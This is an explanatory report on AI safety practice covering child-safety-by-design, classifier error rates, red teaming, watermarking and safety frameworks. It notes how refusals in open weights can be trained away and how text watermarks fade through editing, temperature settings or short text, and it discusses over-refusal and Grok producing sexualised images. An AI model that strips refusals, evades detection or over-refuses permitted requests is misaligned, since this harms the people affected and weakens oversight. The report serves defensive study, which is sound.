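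However, an accurate but opaque system can be better for applicants than a less accurate one that explains its mistakes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. Suppose that 10,000 people who would repay a loan apply for one. An opaque system wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 200, while an explainable system wrongly refuses 5%, or 500. If nobody overturns a refusal by the opaque system, more than 300 of the 500 would have to overturn theirs before the explainable system did less harm. That seems unlikely, because only about half of Belton and colleagues' participants challenged the refusal that ignored income, even with the most effective explanation.

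But lenders can't easily measure the 2%, because they see whether the people they accept repay, but not whether the people they refuse would have repaid. They could estimate this by lending to a small random sample of the applicants the system would refuse, but that costs money. A low average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. A lender that defends an opaque system as reliable should have to show how it measured wrongful refusals.

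A lender should be allowed to use a model that nobody can fully explain only if the lender can identify the data used, test the effect of changing them, and have somebody decide again without the model. Banning all such models would go too far, since the ban would cover any large generative model, even one that only summarises a file for an officer who reads the file anyway. The lender should also have to test the system for errors that applicants are unlikely to notice. In the British study, 92% of people with the data overview challenged a refusal based on false information about the applicant, an error that a lender's general tests could easily miss. Far fewer challenged the refusal that ignored income, but the lender could have found that fault itself by changing the income and seeing that the decision stayed the same.

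## Building safeguards in before release

Once a model has produced a sexual image of a child and somebody has shared it, nobody can recall it, so the developer's best chance of preventing that harm comes before release. Preventing child sexual abuse is also the best-documented case of safety by design, because eleven AI companies have promised to design against it and most have reported on their progress.

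The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks abuse imagery, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%. This implies that the IWF found only 13 in 2024.

### The order of work

A developer can divide safety by design into eight steps. These cover most of what the eleven companies describe doing, though no law prescribes this exact list.

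| Step | What the developer chooses | Main cost | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. List foreseeable harms** | Which misuses and accidents to plan for | Specialists' time | The dated list, with reasons for any omissions |
| **2. Clean the training data** | What to remove, and how strictly | Loss of useful data | Filters used, their error rates, amount removed |
| **3. Train behaviour** | What the model refuses, and what it offers instead | Refusals of harmless requests | The rules, and test results before and after training |
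| **4. Add classifiers** | How suspicious a request or output must be, and what happens to it | Review staff, loss of privacy | Thresholds, missed cases, false alarms |
| **5. Test** | Who attacks the model, and which results block release | Delay, legal risk | Methods, number of attempts, failures, fixes |
| **6. Set product defaults** | Treatment of minors, memory, crisis responses | Convenience, time users spend on the product | Options considered, and reasons for the choice |
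| **7. Stage the release** | Who gets the model first, and what would stop the rollout | Slower launch | Size of each stage, and the results that allowed the next |
| **8. Monitor** | What to track, and how fast to respond | Permanent staff | Reports received, response times, changes made |

The list of harms should be specific enough to test. "Misuse of images" is too vague to act on, but "a user uploads a photograph of someone they know and asks for a fake nude" prompts developers to consider whether the product should edit photographs of real people at all. Any developer that has started work since March 2023 had reason to foresee such harm, because the IWF found a guide to making abuse images with a mainstream image model that month.

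### What eleven companies promised

Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds tools to detect child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on responsible technology, launched three principles in April 2024. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) sets out detailed measures for applying them, meant to be practical enough for an engineering or policy team to adopt.

Under "Develop", companies promise to keep abuse material out of training data, test whether their models can produce it, and make AI-generated images recognisable as such. Under "Deploy", they promise to build safeguards into the finished product, check models before hosting them, and give other developers safety information. Under "Maintain", they promise to remove tools built for abuse from their platforms and search results, fund research, and keep looking for abuse material on their services.

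The signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. xAI is not on the list. Civitai hosts image models made by other people, Invoke sells image-generation software, and Metaphysic makes visual effects for films.

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended a report every three months. Portnoff writes in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* that Civitai and Metaphysic accepted that schedule, as did Invoke when it joined in July 2024, while the other companies agreed only to annual reports. Thorn (2025) then moved all the companies to annual reporting.

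The first annual report, *Safety by Design: Annual Progress Report* by Portnoff and Simpson (2025), covers April 2024 to April 2025. It draws on a survey of the companies, some follow-up interviews and the companies' own published reports, and Thorn did not check any of this information. Thorn supplies detection tools to some of the companies, including OpenAI, so it isn't fully independent.

Companies could choose whether Thorn compared their answers with their promises. The report lists unfinished work for only four of them, the smaller firms that agreed to the comparison:

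| Company | Reported as done by April 2025 | Not yet done |
|---|---|---|
| **Civitai** | Screened prompts and outputs; reviewed all data that users uploaded for fine-tuning | Testing models before hosting them; matching images against verified lists of known abuse material |
| **Invoke** | Screened prompts; blocked models known to be built for abuse | Checking images that users upload or generate |
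| **Metaphysic** | Had people review all training data and all output | Regular adversarial testing |
| **Mistral AI** | Filtered training data; released models in stages | Checking outputs for abuse material; reassessing older models; finding out what safeguards its image supplier had |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI described their measures without such a comparison, and Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI supplied only links to their own reports. These seven companies may therefore have had gaps that aren't listed. Anthropic, for example, reported that it was still setting up checks for known abuse images in its training data.

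Some of the figures may be unreliable. Civitai reported detecting 338,292 prompts that broke its child safety rules and showing 1,691,460 warnings. The second number is exactly five times the first, which suggests that it was calculated rather than counted. In October 2024 Civitai reported blocking more than 400 attempts to upload models built for abuse, but the later annual report gave a total of only 380 since Civitai joined. Civitai may have changed its definition, but readers can't tell whether it did.

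The same report does show signs of real work. Civitai removed 258 models built to produce abuse imagery, and Google wrote more than 19,000 test prompts and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024. A second annual report would show whether the companies closed the gaps, but none seems to have appeared, and Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026), published in August, doesn't mention one.

### Cleaning the data, especially for open weights

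Developers have two main tools for finding abuse imagery in training data. Hash matching compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. It produces very few false matches but misses new material. Classifiers can find new material but make more mistakes. Google uses both. In 2025 it found abuse images in datasets it was preparing and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States.

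A general filter for adult content is a poor substitute for auditing datasets specifically for abuse material. Mistral reported that it had audited 100% of its datasets for abuse material, but Portnoff and Simpson note that this figure refers to its adult content filter. Such filters may miss abuse material that shows no nudity or is of poor quality.

Removing every abuse image from the training data would not be enough, because a model trained on both innocent pictures of children and adult pornography may be able to combine the two. Thorn therefore wants developers of image models to keep these kinds of data apart, and Metaphysic reports doing so. Metaphysic's detector for sexual content is about 95% accurate, but its tools for estimating age are less accurate.

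Even separating the data may fail. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, cites preliminary results from Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University. Her team removed about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children, and the model could still draw a child wearing glasses. The experiment does not show whether removing all of the data would work, but a filter that catches 94% would be good by current standards.

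Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the developer's classifiers and train away the refusals, but can't easily add knowledge the model never had. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. The models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt.

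The results for text and images differ because specialised science is hard to reconstruct from general text, whereas an image model is built to combine familiar things in new ways. A developer of an open image model should therefore consider excluding sexual content altogether. That makes the model less useful to adults who want such images lawfully, but the developer has no later safeguard to rely on. As a partial alternative, Civitai lets people use some of the models it hosts on its own servers, where its filters apply, but not download them.

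### Training the model to refuse, without refusing too much

Next, the developer trains the model to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Meta reports that its products also respond to attempts at child exploitation with helpline details, and Anthropic trains Claude to give a message intended to deter the user.

The usual objection to such training is that it makes models refuse harmless requests. Researchers measure this with tests such as XSTest, which contains 250 safe questions that look unsafe, like how to kill (stop) a Python process. Over-refusal can be dangerous for a child who needs help. Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 American children aged 9 to 17. Those who had experienced an online sexual interaction were twice as likely to ask a chatbot for help as those who had been bullied online. A model that refuses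 every message mentioning sex and a child would not help a 13-year-old who asks how to report an adult.

A developer can reduce this problem by testing for both kinds of error. Suppose new training raises the refusal rate for exploitative requests from 95% to 99%, but also raises it for children asking for help from 3% to 30%. The developer shouldn't release that version, because classifiers can catch many of the remaining exploitative requests, but nothing later in the system will help the children the model refuses.

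### Why most of a good classifier's flags are wrong

An input classifier checks what the user sends, and an output classifier checks what the model produces. Consider an input classifier that detects 95% of violating requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. A service receives 10 million requests, of which one in 100,000 is violating:

| | Violating | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
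| **Requests** | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| **Flagged** | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |

Only 95 of the 10,095 flags (0.9%) are correct. Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even the classifier's low error rate produces many more false flags than correct ones.

The true share of violating requests could be even lower. In the first half of 2026, Thorn's tools processed about 1.1 trillion files and found 1.4 million suspected abuse files, or about one in 780,000. Most of these files were not requests to AI models, so the comparison is rough, but at that rate the same classifier would be right about once in every 800 flags.

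What the developer does with a flag therefore matters as much as the classifier. Blocking a single flagged request is reasonable, because the classifier flags only one harmless request in 1,000 and the user can rephrase. Automatically banning the user is unreasonable because, if the errors are independent, almost one in ten harmless users would trigger at least one false alarm in 100 requests. Automatically reporting users to the police would be worse, since 99 of every 100 reports would be about someone who had done nothing wrong.

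Human review prevents these injustices but is expensive. Reviewing 10,095 flags at two minutes each takes 336 hours. If the 10 million requests arrive in one day, the company needs 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, and some of what they see will be deeply distressing.

A second classifier can reduce the number of flags that people must review. If it keeps 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones, about 90 correct and 100 false flags remain, which one reviewer could handle in a day, but five more cases are missed. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because both classifiers often make mistakes on the same requests. Civitai also takes a user's earlier prompts into account, which helps to distinguish a pattern of abuse from a single badly worded prompt.

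Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector works. Civitai reported that its output detectors were 75% to 80% accurate, but readers can't tell from that figure how many abuse images the detectors missed or how many harmless ones they flagged. In the example above, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. Developers should instead publish the share of violations detected and the share of harmless requests flagged. The share of violations detected is hard to know because a company learns about a miss only if something else catches it. Invoke reported no known case in which its detector had missed an abusive prompt, but that doesn't show there were none.

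Privacy campaigners have a fair objection to scanning every conversation, and false alarms strengthen it because each one may expose an innocent person's private messages to a reviewer. Scanning for known abuse images is easier to justify because the matches are very reliable. For other flags, a developer can reduce the intrusion, though not remove it, by showing the reviewer only the relevant messages, deleting false alarms quickly and recording who looked at what.

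### Testing for images that are illegal to make

Developers can't directly test for the most important failure, producing child abuse imagery, because creating such imagery is generally illegal even if the purpose is to make a model safer. Meta reports that US federal law limits its testing. Testers therefore use lawful substitutes, such as checking separately whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw nude adults. If it can do both, they assume it may be able to combine them.

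*How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (Tech Coalition, 2026), published by an industry association, explains how to conduct and report red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It recommends using experts to find new kinds of attack and automated tests to measure how often known ones succeed. It also warns against judging companies by the number of failures they report, which means little without the number of attempts. This argument obviously serves the industry's interests, but it is correct, and it is also a reason to publish both numbers. Google gave the number of responses it evaluated but not how many failed. Runway, a video-generation company, describes its safeguards in *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) and states that it made 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025, but does not give the number of requests they came from.

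*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced that British ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test models under strict conditions. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, shows that the testing exemption also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The exemption became part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The Act only gives ministers the power to permit testing, so a developer needs to check that the exemption is in force and covers its organisation before it starts.

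Arkansas allows adversarial testing under its own law, but the United States has no federal exemption, so testers there could still face federal prosecution. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Mithani that Congress should create a narrow exemption. The main risk is that offenders would pose as safety testers, which she would address by protecting only a company's employees and contractors. This seems a sensible trade-off, particularly if testers also have to register and keep records. A separate bill on training data would protect companies that follow screening guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*.

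Direct testing would not solve the problem of open weights. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* warns that checks on a base model before release can't fully prevent misuse, because offenders adapt models afterwards. In December 2025, AISI and Thorn published a voluntary protocol that also covers the platforms that host models. When asked in Parliament whether the government would make it compulsory, the minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to existing law and the bill then in progress.

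### Defaults for age, memory and crises

Refusals and classifiers deal mainly with bad requests. But companion chatbots, which play a friend or romantic partner, can do harm through a long series of messages that each look acceptable. The safeguards that matter for these chatbots are product decisions about who may use them, what they remember and what they do when a user is in danger.

The best-known lawsuit is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that the company had designed its chatbots to make children emotionally dependent and had failed to protect them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was at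 fault. By then Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a restriction it could have imposed at launch.

A default for minors works only if the developer can tell which users are minors. Suppose 10% of a million users are under 18, and an age-prediction system correctly classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults. It would miss 10,000 minors and put 90,000 adults into the teenage version. Half the accounts in that version would belong to adults, many of whom would have to submit identification or a photo of their face to leave it.

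Age checks reduce users' privacy, so companies should collect as little data as possible and delete it after the check. But an adult wrongly given the teenage version suffers much less than a person wrongly reported to the police, so a developer can accept many more false alarms in age checks. The developer can also make the ordinary version safer, which reduces the harm to the 10,000 minors it misses.

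Whether to give a chatbot memory is a more difficult choice. Remembering a teenager's previous crisis may help it recognise the next one sooner, but memory also makes it a more convincing companion. *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right*, by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, supports a bill by Senator Ed Markey that would limit persistent memory for minors. A developer could keep a short record of safety concerns and turn off memory for everything else.

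The developer has to decide when the chatbot should respond to a crisis by giving a helpline number, stopping a roleplay or alerting an adult. It should test each decision on new accounts as well as old ones. ChatGPT's parental alerts, for example, start working only after a three-hour delay, so they can be missing on the first evening. Alerts can also harm a child, because a parent may be the person the child is afraid of.

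Defaults are generally better than optional controls because they protect children whose parents never open the settings. LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* describes a study of 108 child safety and privacy changes on 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026. 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* reports that AI services were among the services that mostly built protections in by default. Yet the study found that children's safety had not significantly improved, so the number of new protections is a poor measure of success.

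### Releasing in stages and watching what happens

Mistral typically releases a new model to 5% of users, checks the results and then gradually expands to everyone. Anthropic starts with employees, then selected customers. A staged release can reveal rare failures that internal tests miss. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 requests, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance of missing it. A first stage with 500,000 requests would produce about five cases.

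The company has to notice those five, and it should decide beforehand what would stop the rollout so that it doesn't have to decide under pressure from a launch date. A developer can't withdraw open weights once they are published, but it can first offer the model through its own service and publish the weights only if the results are good.

Monitoring continues after the last stage because users find new attacks and developers change their products. Civitai checks its collection every day for copies of models it has identified as built for abuse. Developers should add successful attacks to the tests for the next model, and new kinds of harm to the list made in the first step. Thorn's *One year of progress protecting children in the age of AI* (2025) reports that companies had few meaningful measures to stop people from using AI agents to automate sexual extortion, or coding tools to build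 apps that make fake nudes.

### Grok, and the laws that followed

In early 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. Many of these appeared publicly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then announced it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing.

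The failure was foreseeable, because apps for making fake nudes had existed for years and Thorn's principles had named them in 2024. Charging for the feature may have reduced the number of images, but it didn't stop the model from making them. A block like the one added later should have been on by default at launch. The main weakness of voluntary commitments is that the companies that most need them can decline to sign, and xAI had made no promise to Thorn.

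The EU responded by banning, in the Omnibus, systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and also covers child sexual abuse material, the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The ban on images of identifiable people exempts systems with adequate safeguards, so whether a product is legal could depend on the developer's records of its filters, tests and error rates. Banned practices carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

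Britain's new law targets offenders, making it a crime to adapt, possess or supply a model optimised for making abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the government's factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers. In the United States, the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Senators Curtis and Schiff, would require child safety by design, parental settings and independent audits.

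Australia has gone furthest towards making safety by design a general duty. On 25 November 2026 its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care, which requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) reports that the law covers AI services, allows fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue, and lets people harmed by a breach take legal action. Companies must also consider addictive design when they assess risks, so the law could apply to a companion chatbot even if it never produces an illegal image.

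A broad duty like this can adapt to new products, but it leaves companies unsure how much they must do. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examines the clarity of the standard, its cost and how age checks affect privacy. "Reasonable steps" will probably become clearer only through guidance and court cases. Until then, a developer is in a much stronger position if it already has a dated list of harms, the error rates of its safeguards and the reasons for its defaults than if it has to reconstruct them after a child has been hurt.

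## Marking generated content so that it can be recognised

Most of the output of generative models is lawful, and much of it is hard to distinguish from photographs or human writing. Developers therefore mark this output, usually invisibly, so that software can recognise it later. The mark helps viewers only if it survives and somebody checks for it or displays a label.

### Who marks and who tells people

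Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the developer of a system that generates text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read and to make it detectable as AI-generated. Under European Commission guidelines (2026), a mark without a working detector does not comply. The duty applies to whoever supplies the finished system. A firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model can use that company's watermark, but remains responsible for whether it works.

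Deployers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or videos that resemble real people, places or events and would seem authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that a cursory sign-off does not count as review and that the developer's hidden mark does not fulfil the deployer's duty.

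Suppose an advertising agency generates a realistic video of a mayor praising a new tram line. The company that supplies the video generator has to embed a hidden mark, and the agency has to show a visible label. A resident who makes the same video at home as a joke is not a deployer and does not have to label it, so the hidden mark may be the only sign that the video is artificial.

Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. That grace period, which has just ended, never covered deployers' labels, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

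The Commission's guidelines exempt source code, single words, image captions and messages that only machines read from the marking duty. They also exempt translations and corrections to spelling and grammar, but not summaries or substantial rewrites.

### What the EU's code asks for

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to comply. The European Commission reports that 266 organisations had signed it by 18 November 2026. The part for developers had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and the part for deployers had 219. A company that does not sign must persuade national regulators that its own measures are adequate.

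Developers that sign must mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs with both a digitally signed record attached to the file and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Plain text needs only the watermark because it has nowhere to store a record, and text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs neither. Deployers can use a free EU icon built around the letters "AI". In user tests, people understood the icon better when it included a word such as "modified".

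The code requires developers to test whether their marks survive compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning. But it sets no maximum rate for missed marks or false alarms, and developers can use their own benchmarks until the field agrees on common ones. A regulator will therefore find it hard to show that a particular detector is too weak. Publishing error rates for each kind of content and each common alteration would at least let outsiders compare developers.

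### California and China put duties on platforms

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, also took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users and requires hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not text. The developer must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free detection tool. An amendment, AB 853, adds duties for large online platforms from 1 January 2027.

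China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, rely much more on visible labels. A service must put a visible label on content that could mislead the public. It must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, containing the service's name and a reference number for the content. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

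| | EU Article 50 | California SB 942 and AB 853 | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden marks** | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Metadata in generated files |
| **Visible labels** | Deployers label deepfakes and some public-interest text | Developers offer users the option | Services label content that could mislead |
| **Platforms** | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must look for provenance data and display it from 2027 | Must check metadata and label what they find |

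Chinese platforms must also label content as possibly AI-generated if the uploader says it is, and as suspected AI-generated if they find other traces of AI generation. Separate labels are sensible because a platform's confidence varies.

The Chinese system makes it easier to trace content to a person, which is useful against fraud but dangerous for dissidents. The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, advise against processing information about a file's creator to mark the file.

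### Signed records

The main standard for signed records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Camera makers and photo-editing companies use it too. When a model produces an image, the developer's software writes a short record, which may include a statement that the image is AI-generated, the name of the tool and the time. The software adds a hash of the image to the record, then signs the record with a private cryptographic key.

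Anyone can check the image with a free program that verifies the signature using the developer's public certificate, recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. If somebody has changed the image since it was signed, the hashes differ. An editing program that supports C2PA can add its own signed record, so the file carries a history of its changes.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it. It can't show that the scene is real, because a genuine camera can photograph a fake image on a screen. The record is also easy to lose by accident. A screenshot doesn't include it, and many programs discard it when they save a copy in another format.

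### Watermarks in images and audio

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID, the best-known system, trains two neural networks together. One makes tiny changes to pixels throughout the image, and the other learns to recognise the pattern. During training, Google crops, compresses and recolours the marked images so that the networks learn a pattern that survives such changes. For audio, SynthID converts the sound into an image of its frequencies over time, marks that image and converts it back.

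A stronger watermark pattern is easier to detect after compression but more likely to be visible, and a detector set to catch faint patterns raises more false alarms. Unlike a C2PA record, a SynthID mark needs a detector made for it, so someone with an image from an unknown source might have to try one company's detector after another. Developers that signed the EU code have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, for example by adding a readable signpost that names the right detector.

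### Fingerprinting and logging

A developer can also recognise its output without marking it. With fingerprinting, the developer stores a compact description of each image or recording and compares later files with the stored descriptions. Unlike the exact hash in a C2PA record, this description changes little when someone resizes or compresses the file. With logging, the developer stores the generated text itself and searches it for matches.

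Both methods still work after a file has lost its marks, but only the company that holds the database can use them. A log of everything a chatbot has written is a serious privacy risk. Bontcheva and colleagues make both optional, do not accept either as sufficient on its own, and require developers to give users control over what is stored.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark in text has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. A model often has several good candidates for the next word. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, both "grey" and "overcast" would fit, and the software normally picks between them at random.

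Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed a simple scheme in 2023. For each new word, the software combines a secret key with the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into two halves, one called "green", and slightly raises the probability of the green words. Because the division changes each time, the same word may be green in one sentence and not in the next. Readers notice nothing, but a tester with the key can reconstruct each division and count the green words.

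In unmarked text, about half the words are green by chance. If a tester finds 130 green words out of 200, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5, or √50. The test score is

z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.24

About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score at least this high. That is strong evidence, but a university that tested 900,000 unmarked essays should still expect about ten false alarms. The calculation assumes the words are independent. A text that repeats one phrase many times can score high by chance, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated sequence only once.

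Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares it to a board game whose players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves are as varied as they would be with dice, but someone who knows the digits can recognise the sequence. The watermark's key replaces the random number that would otherwise settle each word choice, so the model does not favour one set of words overall.

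Critics argue that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences word choice (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the work on the code, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is the reason for the 200-token threshold. Google DeepMind compared users' thumbs-up ratings of marked and unmarked answers in its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference. Such ratings are a crude measure of prose, but human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference either. The critics' argument applies better to the green-word scheme, which does change the probabilities.

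### Why short or predictable text gives weaker evidence

If 65% of the words are green, as in the example above, the strength of the evidence depends on the length. In a 40-word message, 26 would be green:

z = (26 − 20) / √10 = 1.90

About one unmarked message in 35 would score that high, which is far too many to justify accusing anyone. The tester needs four times as much text to double z at the same percentage.

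Predictable text is hard to watermark at any length. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", and a watermark that changed it would make the sentence wrong. Suppose a 200-word factual passage has only 40 places where the model had a real choice. If 26 of those 40 words are green, and so are half of the other 160, the total is 106 and z is only 0.85. About one in five unmarked texts would score that high. The same problem affects computer code, recipes and proofreading, where the model chooses few of the words.

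Editing weakens the evidence gradually, and a complete rewrite removes the mark. If edits remove the pattern from half of the 200-word text with 130 green words, the expected number of green words falls to 115 and z falls to 2.12, a score that about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach.

A developer's settings can also weaken the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that six older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes certain settings, including temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses. With very little randomness, the model nearly always picks its first choice, so the watermark key has almost no effect on the output.

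### Do marks survive uploading?

In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and viewers had to open the description to see this. The same month, the publication Indicator reported a test of 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them and missed some made with their own generators.

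Both tests took place before the European and Californian duties began, so they can't show whether the new laws work, but they do show that voluntary promises didn't. Meta, for example, had announced its approach to labelling AI content in February 2024 (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*).

A tester also can't tell from a missing label whether the platform discarded the mark or kept it and showed nothing. A better test would measure separately whether marks survive and whether the platform displays a label. In a hypothetical test, a tester uploads 400 images, each with a signed record and a watermark, and downloads them again. The signed record survives in 40 and the watermark in 360, but the platform labels only 120. The developer's watermark has mostly worked, and the platform could have labelled at least 240 more images by checking for it.

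Platforms have a reason not to check content for marks. According to Uuk, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. Merely encouraging platforms to preserve marks therefore seems too weak. The EU should require large platforms to look for standard marks and display the result, as California will from January.

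### What a mark proves

A detected mark is evidence that a particular company's system processed the content, but it doesn't show that the content is false. If a press officer writes an accurate statement in French and has Claude translate it, the English version carries a watermark because Claude chose every word. EU law does not require a mark on that translation, but Anthropic applies one anyway. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns companies that press releases drafted by people could pick up an AI signature this way. Light AI proofreading is less likely to leave a detectable mark.

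A missing mark proves even less about where content came from than a mark does. The content may come from an older model, or from an open-weight model whose user left the watermark out. It may be too short to carry a mark, or have lost its mark through editing or deliberate removal. A platform should therefore never present unmarked content as human-made. People can also try to copy a mark onto genuine material, such as a real photograph, so that viewers dismiss it as artificial.

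Misreading a mark does the most harm when someone uses it to accuse a person. Anthropic offers its text detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, among others, but not yet to the general public. The EU code allows this because text detectors can give misleading results. But a school could then test a pupil's essay when the pupil cannot repeat the test or check whether using Claude to translate their own notes would give the same result. The code requires developers to provide a signed copy of a detection result on request. A school that relies on a result should give the pupil the signed copy and look at the pupil's notes and earlier drafts before deciding who wrote the essay.

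## Setting risk thresholds and reporting incidents

Filters and watermarks each deal with a particular harm. A developer also needs a safety framework, which is a set of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. If an incident still occurs, the developer has to work out whom to tell and how quickly.

### How a framework leads to a decision

A safety framework names a risk, defines the level of capability at which the risk becomes serious, and describes the tests that show whether a model has reached that level. It then specifies the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that level, how the company decides whether to release it, and who is responsible for the decision.

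Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, defines two levels of cyberattack capability. A model has "High" capability if it removes existing obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It has "Critical" capability if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

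OpenAI runs automated tests and, where it needs stronger evidence, has experts examine the model more closely. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, such as classifiers that block requests for help with attacks, and strong security for its weights. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and a committee of the board can overturn the decision. OpenAI has since built a Frontier Governance Framework on top of this framework to match the EU's code of practice.

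Suppose a new model breaks into a simulated company network in 12 of 20 attempts. The framework sets no numerical threshold for High, so the advisory group has to judge whether a 60% success rate in a simulation means that the model could automate real attacks. If the group thinks it does, the model cannot be released until stronger safeguards are in place. If the group thinks the simulated defences were too weak to count as "reasonably hardened", the model can be released without those safeguards.

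Ambiguous wording in a safety framework now has legal consequences because SB 53 makes large developers liable for not following their own frameworks. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covers an accusation that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. The dispute was over whether OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by all High models, or only by those that could also work alone for long periods. A company should not be able to release a model until the meaning of its own rule has been settled.

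### What California and the EU require

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework but lets them decide most of its content. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code, which covers only models with systemic risk, sets more of the standard itself.

| | California SB 53 | EU Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | Catastrophic risk, as the law defines it | At least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
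| **Thresholds** | The developer chooses and describes them | Measurable risk tiers, including one that the developer's models have not yet reached |
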